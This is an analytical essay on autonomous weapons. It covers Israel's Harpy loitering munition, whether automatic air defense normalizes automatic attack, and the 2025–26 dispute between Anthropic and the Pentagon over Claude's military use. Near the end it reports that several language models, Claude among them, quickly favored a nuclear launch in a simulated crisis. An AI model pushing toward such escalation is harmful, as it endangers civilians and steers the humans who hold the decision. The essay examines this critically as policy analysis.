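China bought Harpys in 1994. Voice of America's *US, Israel Discuss Curbs on Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005) puts the number at 100 and reports that Washington had approved the sale. A decade later, China sent parts back to Israel for work, and the United States demanded that Israel stop.

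Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* cites a congressional commission's warning that Harpys threatened Taiwan's command centers and American forces nearby. American officials also feared that Israel would add sensors that could find switched-off radars. Washington reportedly suspended cooperation with Israel on a new fighter jet. In August 2005 the two governments signed an agreement that required consultation on sensitive exports but gave the United States no veto. Israel was to end the Harpy deal and compensate China (Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*).

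The dispute was about who owned the weapon and how capable it was, not about automatic attack. Flight International reported that the upgrade would have added a datalink so that troops on the ground could assign Harpys specific targets. If so, the United States blocked a change that would have given people more control over the weapon.

### Harpy and the three conditions

Harpy's crew does set a boundary, but it can enclose a very large area. A square 30 km on each side covers 900 square kilometers, nearly 130 times the area within a Phalanx gun's effective range. The crew is also too far away to reach the hardware if something goes wrong.

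Harpy is defensive only in a loose sense of the word. IAI says it creates a "safe corridor inside enemy airspace", and destroying a missile battery's radar protects the pilots who fly past. But bombing an airfield also protects people from the aircraft based there. If protecting one's own forces during an attack counts as defense, the condition that a weapon be defensive excludes almost nothing. The Pentagon's exemption from senior review is narrower and doesn't cover a weapon like Harpy.

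Air defense crews may transmit only briefly, which creates some time pressure. Watts and Bode quote an IAI executive who described targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. But the original Harpy needs the radar to stay on while it approaches. If it detects a radar 10 km away and keeps flying at 185 km per hour, it arrives more than three minutes later, so an operator could approve or reject the target before then.

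The main obstacles to having an operator approve each attack are that an enemy can jam the radio link and that the operator would have little to check. The original Harpy has no camera, so the operator would have only the radar's signal and a map. Approval would still be useful if the map showed a hospital next to the transmitter, but it would do little to establish what was transmitting.

### Does the target matter more than the purpose?

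IAI advertises Harpy as "fully autonomous" but describes Harop as having a person in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that militaries seem to prefer operator control against targets such as armored vehicles, and to use the autonomous mode only against air defenses. Their purpose can't explain the difference in control, because both weapons are for attack.

The pattern is similar across the industry. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) studied 24 models and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as requiring a person to authorize each strike. Many of those weapons attack vehicles or people.

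Comparing attack with defense for each type of target gives some further support:

| | Target is an object | Target is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Phalanx and similar systems: at least 30 states have or are developing them | South Korean sentry guns: sources disagree on whether they can fire without approval |
| Attack | Harpy: about six states | Kargu-2 drone in Libya: widespread alarm, though nobody has confirmed that it attacked by itself |

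The Libyan case dates from March 2020, when drones that may have included the Turkish-made Kargu-2 attacked a convoy. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* says that using such weapons to hunt people raises "a profound question of responsibility". Harpy had by then been on the market for more than 25 years. If automatic fire were acceptable because it is defensive, a gun guarding a fence should be less controversial than a munition like Harpy, which flies into another country to find a target.

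One objection is that militaries may have kept people in the decision to attack trucks because of engineering limits rather than principle. A radar transmits a distinctive signal, but a parked truck has to be recognized by its appearance, which software did badly when IAI designed these weapons. The target would still matter more than the purpose, but the restraint might disappear as recognition improves.

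The gap between 30 states and six is also a problem for the argument. If a target with a clear signal were enough to make automatic attack acceptable, one might expect Harpy to have sold as widely as ship guns. Part of the gap has other causes. Many navies fear missiles, but few countries plan to break through modern air defenses, and Israel was almost the only seller after the United States, Britain and Germany canceled their own autonomous designs.

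Boulanin and Verbruggen name controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for those cancellations, alongside cost and technical problems. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it couldn't control at all times. That reluctance extended to weapons aimed at objects, since LOCAAS, a canceled American design, hunted tanks, though tanks have crews inside. The US Navy, however, had a version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s that searched for ships by itself, and withdrew it in the 1990s. The type of target therefore seems to be a better explanation for why Harpy has drawn so little protest than for who buys such weapons.

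### What a radar signal leaves out

An air defense radar is a lawful target by its nature, but its signal doesn't show what is around it. The radar may be on the edge of a city, beside a road or on the roof of a building where civilians work. Soldiers may also be inside the radar vehicle. Bode and Watts want a treaty to limit automatic attack to objects that are military by nature and to ban it in populated areas. Harpy would meet the first limit, but its crew could meet the second only by choosing the search area carefully.

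A signal also may not reveal whose radar is transmitting. Two countries at war may own the same model of radar, and the launching side's own batteries may move into the search area after launch. People also mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, as the F-16 pilot who attacked a Patriot radar in Iraq did. But the pilot could have checked with someone by radio, and the original Harpy can't.

Switching the radar off is a fairly good defense against the original Harpy, and it lowers the risk to bystanders because the munition breaks off its attack. But the munition then keeps circling, perhaps for hours, until the radar comes on again, and by then an ambulance could have parked beside the radar.

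### What is known of its use in combat

IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" in its brochure but gives no date, place or target. Harop's record is much clearer. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in April 2016 and again in 2020. An Armenian spokesman said one of the 2016 strikes hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven people. Azerbaijani operators reportedly chose the targets in 2016, so those strikes are not evidence about automatic attack.

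The best-reported use of Harpy itself came in May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) lists Harpys and Harops among the drones that India sent into Pakistan in three waves. The News' *How Pakistan thwarted India’s attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025), a Pakistani report, also names both and puts the total at over 200 drones. Reports from opposing sides agree, so India probably launched Harpys.

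What they hit is much less certain. According to TWZ's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025), India announced that it had neutralized an air defense system at Lahore, a city of millions, but did not name the weapon. An Indian news agency report, *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025), credits Harpys with attacks on Pakistani air defenses. Official sources in press clippings collected by India's defense research agency (DRDO, 2025) instead credit Harops with strikes in Lahore and Karachi.

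Even a confirmed Harpy strike wouldn't show how much the software decided, because a crew that already knew where a radar was could have sent Harpy to a small area around it, much as a pilot fires a HARM. In 2023, Bode and Watts still considered it unclear whether any military had used Harpy in its autonomous mode. The 2025 reports make such use more likely but don't confirm it.

### How much do a few buyers show?

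Boulanin and Verbruggen count six users of the original Harpy. Watts and Bode name five: Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Chile, a suspected buyer, could be the sixth. The group is small but includes two of the world's largest militaries, and none of the five is known to have given up the weapon over its ability to choose its own targets.

A purchase shows that a government wanted the option, but not that it would use the weapon near a city or that other governments would consider that use lawful. Silence from other governments is also weak evidence of acceptance, especially for the 1990s, when there was no organized campaign against autonomous weapons and few people outside the arms trade had heard of Harpy. The evidence would be stronger if a government openly reported that a munition had found and destroyed a radar by itself, and the report drew little objection from others.

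Some recent writing treats automatic attack outside defense as already accepted. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), for example, lists Harpy-type munitions with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems that militaries have fielded for decades. All four are that old, but only Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have crews who can watch what the weapon is doing and stop it.

Taiwan's Chien Hsiang is the clearest sign that demand has spread. It closely resembles Harpy, though the Chien Hsiang's makers call this a coincidence, and has a reported range of 1,000 km. Taiwan planned to build 104 by 2025 for use against Chinese radars and air defenses. Watts and Bode report that analysts think it could attack without an operator. Taiwan could still choose to keep an operator involved.

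IAI has also widened what its munitions can attack. The Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, combines a radar seeker with a camera. It can fly for at least 80 minutes, and IAI offers both operator control and a fully autonomous option. In early descriptions, the autonomous option was only for radars, and an operator handled other targets. IAI's newer brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". This may be sales language, or an operator may still have to approve attacks on anything that isn't transmitting. If neither is the case, a buyer could use it to attack trucks automatically, even though trucks have no distinctive signal and often belong to civilians.

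## Does accepting automatic defense make wider delegation more likely?

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss of the University of Southern Denmark, along with Tom Watts and other colleagues, think the long history of automatic air defense is lowering the standard of human control that governments expect over weapons in general. Michael Horowitz thinks this history shows that people can use autonomous weapons responsibly. There is fairly good evidence that militaries have loosened control over some weapons, but much weaker evidence that air defense was the cause.

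### Two lessons from the same weapons

Bode and Watts call the process an emerging norm, meaning a shared standard of what is appropriate. On their account, each new air defense system leaves its operators a little less to do, and the smaller role comes to seem normal without any government having to decide to lower the standard. If diplomats later write "meaningful human control" into a treaty, governments may take it to mean that a person has a few seconds to press a button.

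Bode's group has since tried to define the abilities people should have. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) lists three: to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. The experts the group consulted also warned against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". A Phalanx operator in automatic mode has only a veto, so the operator's role falls short of this standard when the gun fires. But the crew could meet it earlier, when deciding whether to switch the mode on, because they then know the rules, have time to think and can leave the mode off.

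Horowitz thinks people exercise enough judgment before Phalanx fires in automatic mode, even though the gun selects its own targets. He says sailors normally control the gun directly and switch to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track. A commander has already authorized the defense of the ship, and an operator chooses the mode.

He applies the same reasoning to weapons that attack. His first example is an air-to-air missile for use where an enemy has cut communications. A person launches it, it finds a target with image recognition software, and nobody can call it back. His second is an uncrewed aircraft with orders to shoot down enemy bombers. He considers an autonomous tank a much harder case because it would meet so many kinds of targets and situations, and he suggests as a rule of thumb that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

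That missile lacks two safeguards that Phalanx has. A sailor can stop the gun after a burst, and the gun fires only at objects that threaten the ship. Horowitz compares the missile with today's radar-guided ones, which also steer themselves, and says the only difference is a smarter seeker. But today a pilot usually chooses which aircraft to shoot at. If the new seeker selects the target, it replaces the human judgment that the dispute is about.

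In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre admired an Aegis crew for keeping its own judgment. That example supports the case for well-trained crews more than the case for automatic weapons in general.

The two sides also want different policies. Bode and Watts want a treaty that requires human control over specific targeting decisions. Horowitz wants the Pentagon to stop talking about a person "in the loop" and emphasize who is responsible for using force. He explains that the United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because many existing weapons, including unguided ones, don't allow that much supervision. This partly supports Bode's point, since existing practice is limiting what a government will accept as a standard. It also weakens her historical account, because artillery crews never controlled a shell after firing it, and air defense can't have lowered a standard that many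 older weapons never met.

### Four steps from a ship's gun to an attacking weapon

The argument that automatic defense sets a precedent has four steps:

1. Militaries use automatic defenses for decades.
2. Officials come to see that amount of human control as normal.
3. Governments write rules that require no more than that.
4. Militaries use the looser rules to field automatic weapons for attack.

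Nobody disputes the first step. The best example of the second, in which expectations about human control loosen, is the Patriot missile system. The US Army first discouraged the use of Patriot's automatic mode and later came to rely on it. The Army added oversight after the friendly-fire accidents of 2003, so these expectations can also become stricter.

The Patriot case is evidence that soldiers changed how they used one weapon. There is less evidence that expectations spread from air defense to other weapons, though Horowitz's article is an example. His former office rewrote the Pentagon's directive, and he uses Phalanx to explain what human judgment means, then applies the idea to an attacking missile. In March 2026 he said the US military had used autonomous weapons "for more than 40 years", according to Yudilevich's blog in the Times of Israel.

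The third step fits the 2023 directive, which widened the exemption for automatic defense. But Horowitz gives other reasons for the revision, which would have applied even without Phalanx. The Pentagon has to review its directives every ten years, AI had improved, and the war in Ukraine had shown that jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted weapon.

The fourth step has the weakest support. Israel was selling the radar-hunting Harpy years before it had Iron Dome, so Iron Dome can't have made the Harpy easier to accept. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites an August New York Times report on the use of fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning. Jamming could explain the use of those drones at least as well as habits formed on warships.

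### What would count against the argument?

The US Navy's history counts against the precedent argument. The Navy has kept Phalanx since 1980, but in the 1990s it withdrew the version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships by itself. If automatic defense strongly encouraged automatic attack, the Navy would probably have kept that missile.

Supporters of the argument can reply that engineering limits may explain the Navy's restraint, since software was bad at recognizing most targets until recently. They can also point out that Bode's claim is about the standard of control, which could fall long before anyone fields a new weapon.

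The second reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test unless someone says what would refute it. One test is whether governments keep a stricter standard for attack than for defense. The Pentagon's senior review is such a standard and has lasted since 2012, which counts against the claim. Britain's policy has no separate standard, which is at least consistent with the claim. Another test is whether officials who want more autonomy cite air defense as their reason, as one did in 2026.

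### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the large language model Claude, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

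The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what happened when missile defense came up at a meeting on December 4, 2025. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) describes the threat as an intercontinental ballistic missile instead.

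Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception. The declaration appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and told Albergotti that every draft of the company's proposed contract would have allowed Claude to support missile defense.

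Michael's later account supports part of Anthropic's. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as saying on a podcast that the company offered the Pentagon an exception for defense against the hypersonic missile and then another for a drone swarm. He turned down this approach because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. The Pentagon and Anthropic still dispute whether the offer depended on a phone call.

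Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them. The statement doesn't mention missile defense. It defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people out of the loop entirely, which would exclude Phalanx, since a sailor can stop it. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. He probably meant something similar by the term, because the department already uses Phalanx, which is autonomous under its own definition.

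On the podcast, Michael used the usual arguments for point defense, drawn from the easiest cases, to explain why the Pentagon needed permission for every lawful use. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese missile, and said an automatic response would carry little risk because it would take place in space against something "trying to get you". He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

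This is the clearest public example of an official using automatic defense to argue for something wider. But Michael's main reason was that nobody can list all future uses in advance, which would be a reason to reject exceptions even if automatic ship guns didn't exist. A military can also reasonably worry about arguing over contract terms during an attack.

In an email to Amodei, Michael went further and wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He is right about hardware to the extent that the same missile can often be used for both. But the Pentagon's directive distinguishes between the two uses by exempting local defense from senior review.

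On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He did so under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its terms of use. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during operations.

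On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it may never settle whether a language model can safely choose targets.

OpenAI, a competitor, accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. But OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement also forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the version it released, so outsiders can't check how the limit works or whether it exempts missile defense.

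### Why Phalanx's record says little about learned models

Phalanx's long service is evidence about how a few fixed rules perform. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. In a recording that WBUR (2026) broadcast, Amodei said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. This also raises a question about Anthropic's offer on missile defense, since it is unclear from the public accounts what Claude would do there or why it would be reliable enough.

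An engineer can check a fixed speed limit by testing speeds just above and below it. A language model is harder to test because it accepts any text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the tests anyone could run, and a correct answer to one doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a slightly different one.

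Passing a large test is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If a model handles 10,000 test scenarios without a mistake, the usual rule of thumb puts its error rate probably below 0.03%, but only in situations like those tested. If 5% of real situations are unlike any in the test, and the model gets a fifth of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 1%, more than 30 times that limit. Fixed rules also fail in unexpected situations, as when machine-gun fire set off Iron Dome, but engineers can usually find the rule that triggered the response.

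A language model may also be replaced before it builds up a long record. According to Anthropic's evidence in the San Francisco case, the company can't update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before use, partly by comparing its answers with people's. If a series of such models served well for forty years, that record would be weaker evidence that the latest one will perform well than the same record would be for a gun whose basic rules have hardly changed.

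Testers may not even know the right answer. If a missile is on course to hit a ship, its track shows that firing was correct. No similar physical evidence shows that a building is a lawful target or that a brigade should advance. The answer can depend on who is inside the building or what the enemy intends, and experienced officers may disagree. Testers can compare the model's answers with the officers', but agreement wouldn't prove the model right, because they could all be wrong.

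A learned model wouldn't necessarily make more mistakes than Phalanx. It might recognize a friendly jet that the gun's rules can't distinguish from a missile. A military could also collect much better evidence for a narrow task, such as telling drones from birds, by running the software for months with the weapons disabled, as Aegis crews do with their rules. Horowitz would require new testing for each weapon too. He uses Phalanx to show that automatic fire can leave room for human judgment, and that argument doesn't depend on the next weapon being equally accurate.

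The US military already uses language models to advise on targets. US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. If a person approves each strike, the weapon isn't autonomous under US policy, but that approval can become as cursory as an air defense operator's. An officer who has eight hours to review 200 suggested targets has less than two and a half minutes for each. Unlike a ship's crew, the officer is short of time because the software suggests so many targets, and the commander could ask for fewer.

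AI advice can also influence decisions that formally remain with people. The Pentagon says a person will remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in a simulated nuclear crisis at King's College London, many of the best-known language models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, were quick to favor a launch. A president with minutes to decide would still have the final say, but might find such advice hard to reject.
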